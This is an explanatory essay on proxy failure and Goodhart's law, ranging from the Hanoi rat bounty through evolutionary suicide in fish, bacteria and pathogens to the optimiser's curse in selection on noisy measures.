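# How optimising a proxy can destroy the goal it stands for

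## Goals, proxies and the point at which optimisation does harm

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal, usually because the goal is hard to measure. Governments use test scores as a proxy for what pupils have learned, companies use quarterly returns as a proxy for the value of the firm, and developers train AI systems to maximise a numerical score that they hope tracks what people want. Proxy failure occurs when a proxy diverges from its goal as a person or process optimises it. Moderate optimisation of a proxy often helps the goal, which is why people use proxies. Heavy optimisation can cancel the gain, and sometimes it leaves the goal further from being met than if nobody had measured anything. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, and researchers in education, management, biology and machine learning have encountered versions of it under other names.

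### The Hanoi rat bounty

In 1902 the French colonial government of Hanoi started paying for dead rats. Brown rats had moved into the modern sewers that the French built under their part of the city in the 1890s. Medical researchers had by then worked out that fleas on rats carry bubonic plague, which was spreading from southern China. The city first asked its Vietnamese sewer workers to hunt the rats, and they went on strike. In April it announced a bounty of a few cents for every rat tail that people brought to the police station, the historian Michael Vann told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. City hall chose tails because it did not want people bringing it thousands of rat corpses, Vann told Gilbert (2018) in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*.

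Vann found the story by accident in a colonial archive in Aix-en-Provence, in a file titled "Destruction of Animals in the City". It held about a hundred identical forms recording the number of rats killed each day from April to July. The daily count started at a few hundred, but soon it was often between 7,000 and 14,000, and it peaked at over 20,000. It then fell, and the count on the last form was zero.

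This looked like a great success on the forms, but after about three months officials noticed live rats without tails outside the city. People were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. Officials then found rat farms in the suburban villages and a smuggling network that brought in rats from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the government cancelled the bounty, people released the now worthless rats and the population surged.

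The forms record only dead rats. The hunt may well have reduced the number of living rats in the sewers in its first weeks, but this cannot be determined from the daily totals.

John and colleagues use the episode to introduce four terms. The *regulator* is whatever pursues a goal by giving feedback to others, here the colonial government. The *goal* is the state of affairs that the regulator seeks to bring about, here fewer rats. The *agents* are the things that receive the feedback, here the people who brought in tails. The *proxy* is the output or property of the agents that the regulator uses to approximate the goal, here the number of tails. The same paper applies the scheme far outside government:

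| System | Regulator | Goal | Agents | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 1902 | Colonial government | Fewer rats | Residents | Rat tails |
| Schooling | Government, funders | Knowledge and skills | Teachers, schools | Test scores |
| Peafowl mating | Peahens | Fit offspring | Peacocks | Plumage |
| Social media | The company | Entertainment, for example | Videos and other content | Clicks, time on the platform |
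| Addiction | The brain's system for prioritising behaviour | The person's wellbeing | Competing neural representations of actions | Dopamine signals |

The last three rows use "agent" and "goal" more loosely than usual. An agent in this scheme can be a video or a pattern of synapses. It needs more than one way of producing the proxy, and some feedback that favours the ways that produce more of it, but it doesn't need awareness or intentions. A peahen behaves as if she were trying to have fit offspring, but no one supposes that she has that aim in mind. Biologists assign her the goal because it makes sense of her behaviour, whereas the officials in Hanoi had a conscious goal that they could have stated.

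The officials wanted fewer rats because they wanted less plague, so even a bounty that worked perfectly would have achieved only an intermediate goal. Vann says that the authorities eventually found other measures more effective against the disease, such as quarantining the sick and burning their belongings (these were much more hated).

### Why regulators use proxies anyway

John and colleagues give three reasons why a regulator can rarely reward the goal itself, which for the French would have meant paying for fewer rats instead of for tails.

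The first is legibility, meaning what the regulator can observe. Nobody could continuously count the rats in Hanoi's sewers. Even a count would not have helped in paying individuals, because a drop in the total does not show who caused it. If pay had depended on the total, everyone would have had a reason to leave the hunting to their neighbours. A clerk could count tails, and a rat catcher could be sure of being paid for them.

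The second is prediction. To write a measure that perfectly captures a complex goal, the regulator would need to foresee every action an agent might take and all its consequences. John and colleagues compare such a regulator to Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows the state of the whole universe and can calculate its future. A regulator without that power writes its measure with a limited set of circumstances in mind, as the French did when they failed to foresee rat farms.

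The third reason is that regulators have to choose. To choose consistently between any two options, a regulator must rank them so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Options ranked this way can usually be placed on a single numerical scale. This pushes regulators towards one number, even when the goal has many parts and even though some goals, by the paper's own account, cannot be ranked this way.

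This third argument explains less than the other two. It shows why a regulator ends up with a single scale, but a single scale could in principle be the right one. The scale is wrong because the regulator cannot see the goal or cannot foresee what agents will do. The need to rank makes this worse by forcing whatever the regulator does know into one figure.

John and colleagues argue that an imperfect proxy comes under pressure to fail when the feedback matters to the agents and the system is complicated enough that some causes raise the proxy without raising the goal. They sort the causes into three groups: actions that serve only the goal, actions that serve only the proxy, and actions that serve both. The regulator rewards the proxy to encourage actions that serve both, but actions that serve only the proxy get the same reward. Those are often easier, so effort shifts towards them and away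 from actions that serve only the goal, which go unrewarded. This can happen without deliberate gaming, because random variation and selection will eventually find the easier actions too.

The paper also hypothesises that more complicated systems are more prone to this, but it says nobody has tested the idea rigorously. It lists several things that limit the drift. Some biological signals are directly and causally tied to the quality they advertise, so an animal cannot fake them. Some proxies still rank the agents correctly even when everybody's score inflates. And a regulator that itself faces competition has a reason to drop a bad proxy, which a colonial administration with no rival mostly lacked.

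### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Three statements of the problem circulate, often as if they were one.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, presented his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, with the recent trouble over monetary targets in mind. According to this law, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he had meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He contrasted it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's more developed argument that people change their behaviour when the authorities change how they control the economy. Goodhart thought his line contained the core of that argument and went a little further, since authorities with a target also want to be seen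 to hit it. They may change their own conduct, or ignore manipulation they notice, so that they can claim success.

Goodhart's law is about a genuine relationship between two quantities, one that depends heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Spurious correlations also tend to vanish, but Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law is not about them.

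Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, wrote about the evaluation of social programmes. His law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more reason others have to corrupt the figures, and the more likely the indicator is to damage "the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The usual citation is Campbell (1979), *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, but a version of the paper was in print under the same title in 1976 (Campbell, 1976), and he presented one at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. This was a year before Goodhart's Sydney paper, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that Campbell arguably has precedence.

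The sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart predicts that a correlation will break, and Strathern that a measure will stop measuring well. Either prediction could come true while the goal itself kept improving. Only Campbell includes damage to the underlying process in his law. Apart from Campbell's "the more", none of the three addresses quantity. They don't say how far one can optimise a proxy before it fails, or whether some amount of optimisation does good.

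### The turning point

Let *p* stand for optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a process selects or searches for high values of the proxy *M*. As *p* increases, *M* keeps rising. The goal *G* often rises with it for a while, levels off, and then falls. The value of *p* at which *G* peaks is the turning point, and any optimisation beyond it is overoptimisation.

Suppose, for example, that *M* = *p* and *G* = *p* − *p*²/10. The slope of *G* is 1 − *p*/5, so the goal rises until *p* = 5, where it peaks at 2.5, and then falls. At *p* = 8 the proxy has risen to 8, but the goal has fallen to 1.6. At *p* = 10 the goal is back at zero, where it started, and beyond 10 the optimisation has done net harm.

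People can easily argue past each other by confusing the turning point with the break-even point. Someone who compares *p* = 8 with no optimisation will correctly conclude that the metric works, while someone who compares it with *p* = 5 will correctly conclude that the metric is doing damage.

The curve is dangerous because the regulator generally sees only *M*, and *M* gives no sign of the turning point. Below that point the proxy and the goal rise together, so a regulator who checks one against the other during a trial period will find that the proxy performs well, and may take this as a reason to push harder. The surviving daily series from Hanoi records only the proxy, so it is impossible to say where the turning point was, or whether the goal rose at all before it fell.

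Not every proxy produces this curve. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the general problem as using a metric so heavily that further optimisation becomes "ineffective or harmful". Weak Goodhart is the ineffective case, in which the goal levels off, and strong Goodhart is the harmful one, in which it declines. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) add a third label, benign, in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi write that researchers have tried in the past few years to distinguish formally between proxies whose optimisation helps the goal and those whose optimisation harms it.

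Optimising a proxy can make it less informative, waste resources or harm the goal itself, and Hanoi's rat bounty did all three within a few months. Once people were farming and smuggling rats, the daily count was no longer much of a guide to the number in the sewers, and this would have been true even if the sewers had been emptying at the same time. Paying for a dead rat from a village on the other side of Tonkin was a waste, because it left the city with as many rats as before. Only breeding rats and then releasing them did harm in the strong sense, because it added to the population that the bounty was supposed to reduce. John and colleagues make the same distinction when they note that breeding rats damaged the goal directly, whereas in their basic scheme pursuing the proxy merely draws resources away from the goal.

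A regulator would want to know whether a proxy has only become uninformative or whether optimising it further now harms the goal. In the first case, a second, independent measure may be enough. In the second, the regulator needs to optimise the proxy less, and a better measure alone will not solve the problem.

### The forms that proxy failure takes

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures by what breaks the link between proxy and goal. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise, so the selected options are on average worse than they look. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into extreme conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the regulator's intervention changes the causal structure that made the proxy track the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents with their own goals exploit the proxy or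 cause its collapse.

These often occur together. The Hanoi rat bounty is mainly adversarial and matches what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, in which the regulator pays for a metric and the agents find another way to produce it that the regulator had not considered. The name comes from a story about a British bounty on cobras in colonial India, which they call a "supposed" event, whereas the Hanoi bounty is documented in written records.

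Garrabrant originally described "(at least) four" mechanisms, and two further patterns deserve separate treatment. These patterns describe what is lost, while the four mechanisms describe how the proxy stops tracking the goal, so a single case can fit both a pattern and a mechanism.

One way optimising a proxy does harm is by sacrificing the parts of the goal that the proxy leaves out. Most goals have several components, and most proxies cover only some of them. When time, money or attention is limited, people tend to divert it from the unmeasured components to the measured ones, because nobody is rewarded for protecting the unmeasured ones. This can happen even when the proxy is perfectly accurate about the components it covers.

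The other is a conflict between short and long horizons. A regulator usually needs feedback soon, so it rewards early results, but the goal may depend on consequences that arrive years later. Manheim and Garrabrant touch on this when they list errors from "myopic consideration of goals" among the failures of machine learning. Quarterly returns are a familiar example in business. The most extreme cases come from biology, where natural selection favours whatever currently leaves more descendants than its rivals, which can in some circumstances drive a whole population to extinction.

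## How selection for short-term reproduction can drive a population extinct

A gene becomes more common when its carriers leave more surviving offspring than other members of the same population, whether the population is growing, stable or shrinking. Biologists therefore distinguish relative fitness, which is reproduction compared with rivals, from absolute fitness, which is the number of surviving offspring and determines whether the population grows. *Causes of maladaptation* (Brady, Bolnick and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction for poorly adapted populations. A population is relatively maladapted if its fitness is below some benchmark, such as the highest fitness that any trait would allow. It is absolutely maladapted if its members leave fewer than one successor each on average, in which case it will die out unless something changes.

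In the vocabulary of proxies, relative fitness is the proxy, and the goal that biologists assign is the population's survival.

### Why harm to the population does not slow a gene's spread

Suppose that the carriers of a heritable trait make up a share *p* of a population. Each carrier leaves *w* surviving offspring on average, all of them carriers too, and the average over the whole population is *w̄*. The carriers' share in the next generation is then

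*p*′ = *p* × *w* / *w̄*

Whether a type gains share depends only on the ratio of its fitness, *w*, to the population's mean fitness, *w̄*. Suppose a mutation makes a grazing animal eat faster than its neighbours. Carriers leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but as they become common they strip the pasture. This reduces both types' offspring by the same proportion, so it cancels out of the ratio. Eventually non-carriers may leave 0.8 offspring each and carriers 0.88, so the carriers are still gaining share while both types die out.

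The delay before the damage appears makes this worse. A new mutant is rare, so it lives in conditions that other types have created. Theorists such as Parvinen and Brännström (2016), in *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals*, predict its fate from its invasion fitness, which is its growth rate while it is still rare among the residents. The first fast eater grazes a pasture that slow eaters have left in good condition. Its descendants ruin the pasture once they are common, but by then selection doesn't favour a return to slow eating, because a slow eater among fast ones lives on the same ruined pasture and gets less of it than they do.

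The harm counts against a trait in selection if it falls mostly on the animals that carry the trait or on their relatives. If animals live in separate groups, and groups of fast eaters starve first, restraint can spread. Poultry breeders have used this effect by selecting whole groups of hens instead of individuals.

### A population of cooperators and defectors

A small model can show the whole process. Let *p* now be the share of cooperators, who contribute to something that benefits everyone. The rest are defectors, who use it without contributing. Each generation, the number of defectors is multiplied by 0.8 + 0.5*p*, so defectors do better when there are more cooperators. Cooperators get the same benefit, but contributing lowers their multiplier by 0.1, to 0.7 + 0.5*p*.

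Defectors are ahead by 0.1 whatever the value of *p*, so they gain share in every generation. The growth of the whole population is the average of the two rates, weighted by how common each type is:

*p*(0.7 + 0.5*p*) + (1 − *p*)(0.8 + 0.5*p*) = 0.8 + 0.4*p*

This is above 1 when *p* is above a half. The population grows while cooperators are in the majority and shrinks once they are not. A population of cooperators alone would grow by 20% per generation, and one of defectors alone would shrink by 20%. Here is a run that starts with 990 cooperators and 10 defectors:

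| Generation | Share of cooperators | Growth factor | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 1.196 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 97.8% | 1.191 | 5,900 |
| 20 | 95.2% | 1.181 | 32,800 |
| 30 | 89.6% | 1.158 | 160,000 |
| 40 | 78.7% | 1.115 | 599,000 |
| 50 | 59.8% | 1.039 | 1,330,000 |
| 55 | 47.7% | 0.991 | 1,470,000 |
| 60 | 35.2% | 0.941 | 1,270,000 |
| 70 | 14.8% | 0.859 | 445,000 |
| 80 | 4.7% | 0.819 | 75,800 |
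| 90 | 1.3% | 0.805 | 9,370 |
| 100 | 0.4% | 0.801 | 1,050 |
| 120 | 0.02% | 0.800 | 12 |

The population peaks at about 1.5 million in generation 55, is back near its starting size by generation 100, and drops below one individual in generation 132. Defectors outreproduce cooperators throughout. The number of defectors keeps rising for about four generations after the total population starts to fall, because a defector still replaces itself as long as cooperators make up more than 40% of the population.

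Selection for defectors never helped the population, since the growth factor falls from the first generation. The population column resembles the curve with a turning point, in which optimisation helps for a while and then hurts, but here the numbers rose because most of the population was still cooperating. The population peaked at 1.5 million in generation 55, when it would have been about 18.8 million had the share of cooperators stayed at 99%. Nobody could have seen this shortfall of more than nine tenths from a headcount.

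The model is deliberately crude. It has no limit on growth and no randomness, and every individual benefits equally from every cooperator, however far away. The last assumption matters most, because in real populations cooperators often live next to other cooperators.

### Evolutionary suicide: gradual decline and sudden collapse

Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when adaptation by natural selection drives a population extinct. A more familiar cause of extinction is an environment that changes faster than a population can adapt. In evolutionary suicide, the population dies out because it adapts successfully, in the sense that fitter types keep replacing less fit ones.

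In the cooperator model, the growth factor falls gradually below 1 and the population dwindles over dozens of generations. In a sudden collapse, the population keeps a healthy size while its traits evolve, until they reach a threshold beyond which it can't sustain that size. One more small change in the same direction then makes the population crash.

Some theorists reserve the term "evolutionary suicide" for sudden collapse. Hin and de Roos (2019), in *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, define it as adaptation towards self-extinction across a discontinuous change in a model's equilibria. A good reason to focus on sudden collapse is that selection can prevent a gradual one. Suppose that a population's equilibrium size shrinks smoothly towards zero as a trait evolves, and that individuals affect each other only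 through crowding. Near extinction, individuals are so sparse that they barely affect each other. Selection then favours whatever does well in an empty habitat, which moves the trait away from the value that would cause extinction. This argument doesn't apply to the cooperator model, because the harm there depends on the share of defectors rather than on crowding, and nearly all individuals are defectors even when few are left.

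Hin and de Roos work out an example with a predator whose diet changes as it grows, as it does in many fish. The young compete with a smaller species for a shared food, and the adults eat that smaller species. The community can settle into either of two stable states. In one, the adult predators eat enough of the smaller species to leave food for the young predators to grow up. In the other, the smaller species eats so much of the shared food that young predators cannot mature, so there are no predators.

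A body that is good at the juvenile diet is bad at the adult one, and vice versa. Selection pushes the predators to specialise more and more in one stage of life. Each step benefits the individuals that take it, but eventually the community tips into the state without predators. The predators can't re-establish themselves because the other stage of life is now too poorly adapted. Hin and de Roos found that this happened to predators that were not cannibals. When adults also ate the young of their own species, selection on the trade-off stabilised and could keep the population away from the threshold.

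A model of soil microbes resembles the cooperators and defectors more closely. These microbes release enzymes that break down dead organic matter outside the cell, and any nearby cell can use the dissolved food. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation reveals how microbial adaptation influences soil* (Abs, Leman and Ferrière, 2020) models microbes in which the share of resources invested in enzymes evolves by small mutations. In a single well-mixed patch, selection always favoured cells that invested slightly less than the others. Over repeated runs, investment fell to the minimum a population needed to survive, and most of the ten populations went extinct. Each population had only around ten cells, so chance presumably contributed to the extinctions.

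Enzyme production could persist, however, when Abs and colleagues linked many patches into a grid. Cells could move to neighbouring patches, populations in single patches sometimes died out by chance, and dissolved food spread slowly. When cheaters ruin a patch, it becomes available to newcomers, and where food spreads slowly, cells that make more enzyme get more of the food it releases. Soil is much more like the grid than the single patch, which matters when judging the pessimistic models.

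Selection for individual advantage can also benefit a population. Parvinen and Brännström modelled animals that search for breeding sites and can see how many others have already settled in each one. In the simplest version, an animal can reproduce only if it has a site to itself. Animals that settle anywhere overcrowd the sites, and if each successful breeder has many offspring, the population swings chaotically from generation to generation. Settling in an occupied site wastes the settler's own chance of breeding, so the animals evolved to settle only in empty sites, and the swings disappeared. Parvinen and Brännström found that evolution generally stabilised their populations and only occasionally drove one extinct.

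So evolutionary suicide can happen under quite ordinary assumptions, but those assumptions don't determine how often it happens. That depends on how often a trait that benefits its carriers spreads its harm across the whole population, and on how freely the population mixes.

### The Trojan gene

The best-known prediction of this kind about a real animal concerns genetically modified fish. In *Possible ecological risks of transgenic organism release when transgenes affect mating success*, Muir and Howard (1999) asked what would happen if a few fish carrying an added growth-hormone gene escaped into a wild population. They pointed out that the gene could spread if it helped males win mates. Most people had expected it to disappear, because modified animals tend to survive less well.

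They worked with the Japanese medaka, a small freshwater fish that breeds well in aquariums. *Transgenic fish could threaten wild populations* (Purdue News, 2000) reported that 30% fewer modified young than ordinary young survived to the age of three days. Among ordinary medaka, large males got about four times as many matings as small ones. The researchers assumed that males enlarged by the gene would have the same advantage, but had not observed this in modified fish. They then put both numbers into a computer model. *Trojan fish?* (India Environment Portal) describes the model's main result, in which 60 modified fish join a wild population of 60,000 and the population goes extinct within 40 generations. A single modified fish could have the same effect, but more slowly.

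A rough calculation shows where a figure like 40 comes from. Young carriers survive at 70% of the normal rate. Male carriers get four times the usual matings and female carriers the usual number, so while the gene is rare it multiplies each generation by about

(4 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.7) / 2 = 1.75

At that rate, a gene that starts in one fish in a thousand takes around 12 generations to become common. Once almost every male is large, being large no longer wins extra matings, but the loss of young remains. A population that was only just replacing itself now shrinks by 30% per generation, falling from 60,000 fish to less than one in about 31 generations. The two stages together take a little over 40 generations.

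One weakness of the calculation is that it assumes losing 30% of the young shrinks the population by 30%. Like Muir and Howard's model, it leaves out density dependence, the tendency of survival or breeding to improve when numbers fall. Many fish produce far more young than their habitat can feed. If some die early, the others may have more to eat and survive better, so a population with enough spare young could persist at a smaller size with the gene. Muir told Purdue News that the results should be interpreted conservatively, because nature is less orderly than the model and changes in the fish's other genes could cancel the effect.

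Later work by the same group supported the premise about mating. Science News' *fishy alpha males* describes mating experiments with modified medaka and a model that predicted extinction at 50 generations. Howard said in the article that it was unclear how well the laboratory results would predict what happens in the wild.

Pennington, Kapuscinski and colleagues tested the prediction directly on medaka in *Full life-cycle assessment of gene flow* (2010), using two growth-enhanced lines that Muir had produced. They stocked nine large tanks with wild-type fish, added modified fish to six of them, and let all the fish breed freely. The first experiment began with 20 modified fish among 353 wild ones and lasted six months. The modified fish vanished from three tanks, became rarer in one and became more common in two. The second experiment began with 40 modified fish among 477 and ran for 19 months,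 or up to about nine medaka generations. At the end, five of the six tanks had no modified fish, and the other had one among 49 fish.

None of the modified populations died out, but a bacterial infection killed most of the fish in all nine tanks, including the three that had never held a modified fish. Final numbers did not differ significantly between the tanks with the gene and those without.

These fish also lacked the mating advantage that the Trojan gene requires. Pennington and colleagues let a wild-type male and a modified male compete for a female. With one modified line, only the wild-type male took part in 53% of matings, and only the modified male in 27%. With the other line, the figures were 37% and 18%. Both males took part in the remaining matings. One likely reason the modified males had no advantage is that the gene hardly made the adults bigger. One line was heavier than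 wild-type fish at seven weeks, but the difference had gone by ten weeks. The wild and modified fish also came from different strains, so other genes may have affected the results. The experiment therefore shows that a growth gene doesn't automatically produce a Trojan gene, but it didn't test what happens when modified males are four times as successful.

Common carp are a better test of whether size helps males reproduce, because the modified carp males were much larger than the unmodified ones. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2013), in *Transgenic Common Carp Do Not Have the Ability to Expand Populations*, put six modified males, six of their unmodified brothers and six wild-type females into an outdoor pond. The modified males weighed 1.3 to 2.6 kilograms and their brothers 0.8 to 1.2. After eight days of spawning, the researchers removed the parents, left the eggs and young alone, and collected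 1,200 juveniles about forty days later. They identified the parents of 1,138 of these by genetic testing.

The modified males had fathered 444 of the surviving juveniles, and their brothers had fathered 694. Each modified male carried the gene on only one of two chromosomes, so half of his offspring should have inherited it, but only 54 of the 444 had it. Carriers were surviving at about 14% of the rate of their non-carrier siblings. Lian and colleagues corrected for these deaths by doubling the number of non-carrier offspring, and found that the modified males had fertilised about 53% of the eggs. They treat this as equal mating success. Carp spawn in groups, so a large male cannot keep the others away.

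Carriers get no extra matings and most die within weeks, so the gene has no way to spread. Lian and colleagues expect it to eventually disappear from a natural population, but they followed only one breeding season and did not observe this.

A team that included Muir and Howard watched a gene disappear from zebrafish populations. Purdue University's *Evolution in action* (2015) describes 18 mixed populations of wild-type fish and Glofish, which carry a sea anemone gene that makes them glow red. The team tracked more than 18,500 adult fish over 15 generations, and the red type vanished from every population but one. Females preferred the red males when the experimenters kept rival males apart. When both kinds of male shared a tank, wild-type males chased the red ones away and sired two and a half times as many young.

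This experiment tested the method rather than the Trojan effect, since the red gene did not increase growth or reduce viability, and it lowered mating success instead of raising it. The researchers measured the fitness of each type and used a demographic model to predict how fast the red fish would disappear. The observed decline followed the prediction closely. This makes the 1999 result more credible as a claim about what would happen in a fish with both the measured loss of viability and the assumed mating advantage. The medaka tanks and the carp pond suggest that such fish are uncommon.

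### Cheating in a social bacterium

The closest thing to a laboratory demonstration of evolutionary suicide comes from *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When food runs out, tens of thousands of its cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority turn into spores, which can survive the famine, and the rest die or stay as ordinary cells. The cells have to exchange several chemical signals to do this, and some mutants are bad at it. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024) explains that these mutants are cheaters because they produce few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal cells.

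This recreates the cooperator model in a dish. The cheaters' advantage is relative to normal cells, so they can spread even while the group as a whole makes fewer spores. When cheaters are rare, enough normal cells do the signalling for the group to make about as many spores as usual. As cheaters take over, the total falls. Starvation kills most of the cells that are not spores, so the next generation starts from whatever spores there are.

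In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) mixed cheating strains of bacteria with the wild type. Several times over, they starved each mixture until the bacteria formed spores, then let the spores germinate and multiply. Some cheaters stayed common without doing much damage to the population, while others persisted only after the population had crashed. Some drove themselves extinct while the wild type survived, and in some mixtures both strains died out.

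Only one of the last two outcomes is the extinction of the whole population. In the other, the crash eliminates only the cheaters that caused it, and the remaining cooperators can rebuild. Whether a population recovers this way can depend on how few spores remain at its lowest point. A model that tracks only average growth, like the one in the table, cannot capture this effect.

Fiegna and Velicer set up their mixtures by hand and ran them for a short time, so the experiment shows what cheaters can do once they are established, but not how often they become established. Cooperators can also evolve a defence. *The Limits of Our Explanation* (2024) describes experiments by Manhes and Velicer in which a cooperating strain continuously exploited by cheaters evolved to suppress them, probably by releasing something that inhibits their growth. Natural soil populations are also a patchwork of different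 strains, and a cheater that can exploit one strain may gain nothing from its neighbour.

### Pathogens that adapt to a single host

The same conflict occurs in disease, on a much shorter timescale. A pathogen multiplies for many generations inside one person, where selection favours the variants that reproduce fastest. But it must reach someone else to outlast that infection. In 1994 Bruce Levin and James Bull proposed that some of the worst diseases result from such short-sighted evolution, in which a mutant gains an advantage within the patient and makes the patient gravely ill, but is no better at spreading to other people.

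Their candidates were bacterial meningitis, poliomyelitis and AIDS. The bacteria that cause meningitis usually live harmlessly in the nose and throat and spread to other people from there. Bacteria that get into the fluid around the brain have food and few competitors but cannot spread from there to another host. Poliovirus lives mainly in the gut and passes from person to person in faeces. When it invades the nervous system, it can paralyse the patient, but this does little or nothing to help it spread. HIV evolves within a patient for years, and variants that replicate faster or infect more kinds of cell can take over even if they do nothing to help the virus reach a new host.

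Here the population inside the patient dies, but the species survives because each new infection starts from strains that left the patient. Mutants stuck in the brain leave no descendants. Transmission therefore keeps removing the mutants produced by short-sighted selection, much as the death of ruined patches protects cooperation in the soil model.

Levin and Bull's account is a hypothesis, and a simpler explanation for bacterial meningitis is that ordinary bacteria might occasionally end up in the wrong place by accident. Their account requires the invading bacteria to differ genetically from those in the same patient's throat and to have an inherited advantage in the place they invade. Without such a difference, selection does not explain the disease, which is an accident that harms both the patient and the bacteria.

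### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The case for evolutionary suicide rests mostly on models. Experiments have confirmed some of the steps, above all that cheaters can spread and cause a population to collapse, but mostly in microbes under conditions the experimenters chose. Field observations have added little evidence so far. To establish a convincing case in the wild, researchers would have to follow a trait as it spread through a population, show that its carriers were out-reproducing their rivals, and show that the trait caused the extinction, rather than the weather or a new predator.

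The last step is especially hard because we can't tell from a count of extinctions how many happened through evolutionary suicide. Brady and colleagues note that most of the populations and species that ever lived have gone extinct, and that maladaptation is common among living ones. But they list nine ways maladaptation can arise, many of which involve no short-sighted selection. For instance, immigrants can bring in unsuitable genes, or the habitat can get worse. Evolutionary suicide belongs among the feedbacks on their list, in which a population's own evolution changes which traits do well.

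Beekeepers in southern Africa have seen something close to this kind of extinction. Workers from a parasitic lineage of the Cape honeybee enter the colonies of a neighbouring subspecies and lay eggs that develop into more parasites, which do little work. The parasites outbreed their hosts, and the colony eventually collapses. This kills a colony rather than a whole population, and the parasites can move to another colony as long as they can find one.

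The fossil record allows a test over millions of years. Ostracods are tiny crustaceans whose hinged shells fossilise well. In many species, males have longer shells than females to make room for large reproductive organs, so the difference in shape roughly measures how much males invest in competing for fertilisations. In 2018, Maria João Fernandes Martins and colleagues used this measure to compare ostracod species from the Late Cretaceous. They found that the species with the greatest male investment had much higher estimated extinction rates than those with the least.

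Competition among males can also protect a species, because males with harmful mutations tend to lose and so pass fewer of them on. In these ostracods, the costs seem to have outweighed any such benefit. But the result is a correlation between species, and those that invested heavily in males may have differed in other ways that made them vulnerable. The shells also don't show how the extinctions happened. Heavy investment in males may have reduced the populations directly, as in the models of evolutionary suicide, or it may have left them with fewer resources to survive a change in the environment.

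## Selecting on a noisy measure

In evolutionary suicide, a spreading trait damages something that the whole population depends on. A proxy can also fail when nobody damages anything, simply because it contains errors. Suppose a university admits students by exam. Each student's mark *M* is the sum of their real ability *G* and an error, such as luck with the questions or a bad night's sleep:

*M* = *G* + error

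Even if the errors average zero over all the candidates, they average above zero among those with the highest marks, because candidates reach the top partly by being good and partly by being lucky. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most fundamental form of the problem because any inexact measure produces it.

### The optimiser's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) described the same effect for someone choosing between projects. They showed that the chosen project will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

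If three projects are all worth zero and the estimate of each one's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. Whoever picks that project should therefore expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. With 30 worthless projects it is about 2, according to a textbook passage by Russell and Norvig quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

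Disappointment shrinks when the projects differ in true value, but by less than the original paper reported, because its simulation contained an error. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction put the expected disappointment at 0.54 instead of 0.22 when the true values lie one standard deviation of error apart. At that separation, the chooser picks the best project 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the disappointment is only 0.07. The curse is therefore strongest where the options are hard to tell apart, which is also where picking the wrong one loses the least value.

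### When the error is normal

Let *G* have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the error be normal too, independent of *G*, with mean 0 and variance *e*². The variance of *M* is then 1 + *e*². The covariance of *G* and *M* is 1, since the error doesn't vary with *G*. The best prediction of the goal multiplies the score by the covariance divided by the variance of *M*:

E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* / (1 + *e*²)

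If *e* = 1, a score of 4 predicts a goal value of 2, and the other 2 is luck. The next table shows the effect of picking the highest scorer from larger and larger groups, still with *e* = 1.

| Number of candidates | Average score of the winner | Average goal value of the winner | Goal value if one could select on *G* itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
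| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

As selection gets stricter, the gap between the score and the goal widens, and so does the loss compared with selecting on the goal itself. But the goal also keeps rising throughout, so a regulator who responded to the widening gap by selecting less would achieve less of the goal.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to lower each estimate before choosing, by combining it with a prior expectation. The formula above does this for normal distributions. If all the estimates are equally noisy and have the same prior, the correction makes the expectations more realistic without changing the ranking. With unequal noise, the ranking can change. A score of 4 with an error variance of 1 predicts a goal value of 2, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.25 predicts 2.4, so the lower score is the better choice. The correction depends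 on having a sensible prior, and readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* pointed out that finding one is often the hard part. Large companies that run many experiments can estimate a prior from their own past results. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that a correction of this kind reduced the bias better than existing methods in evaluations at Meta.

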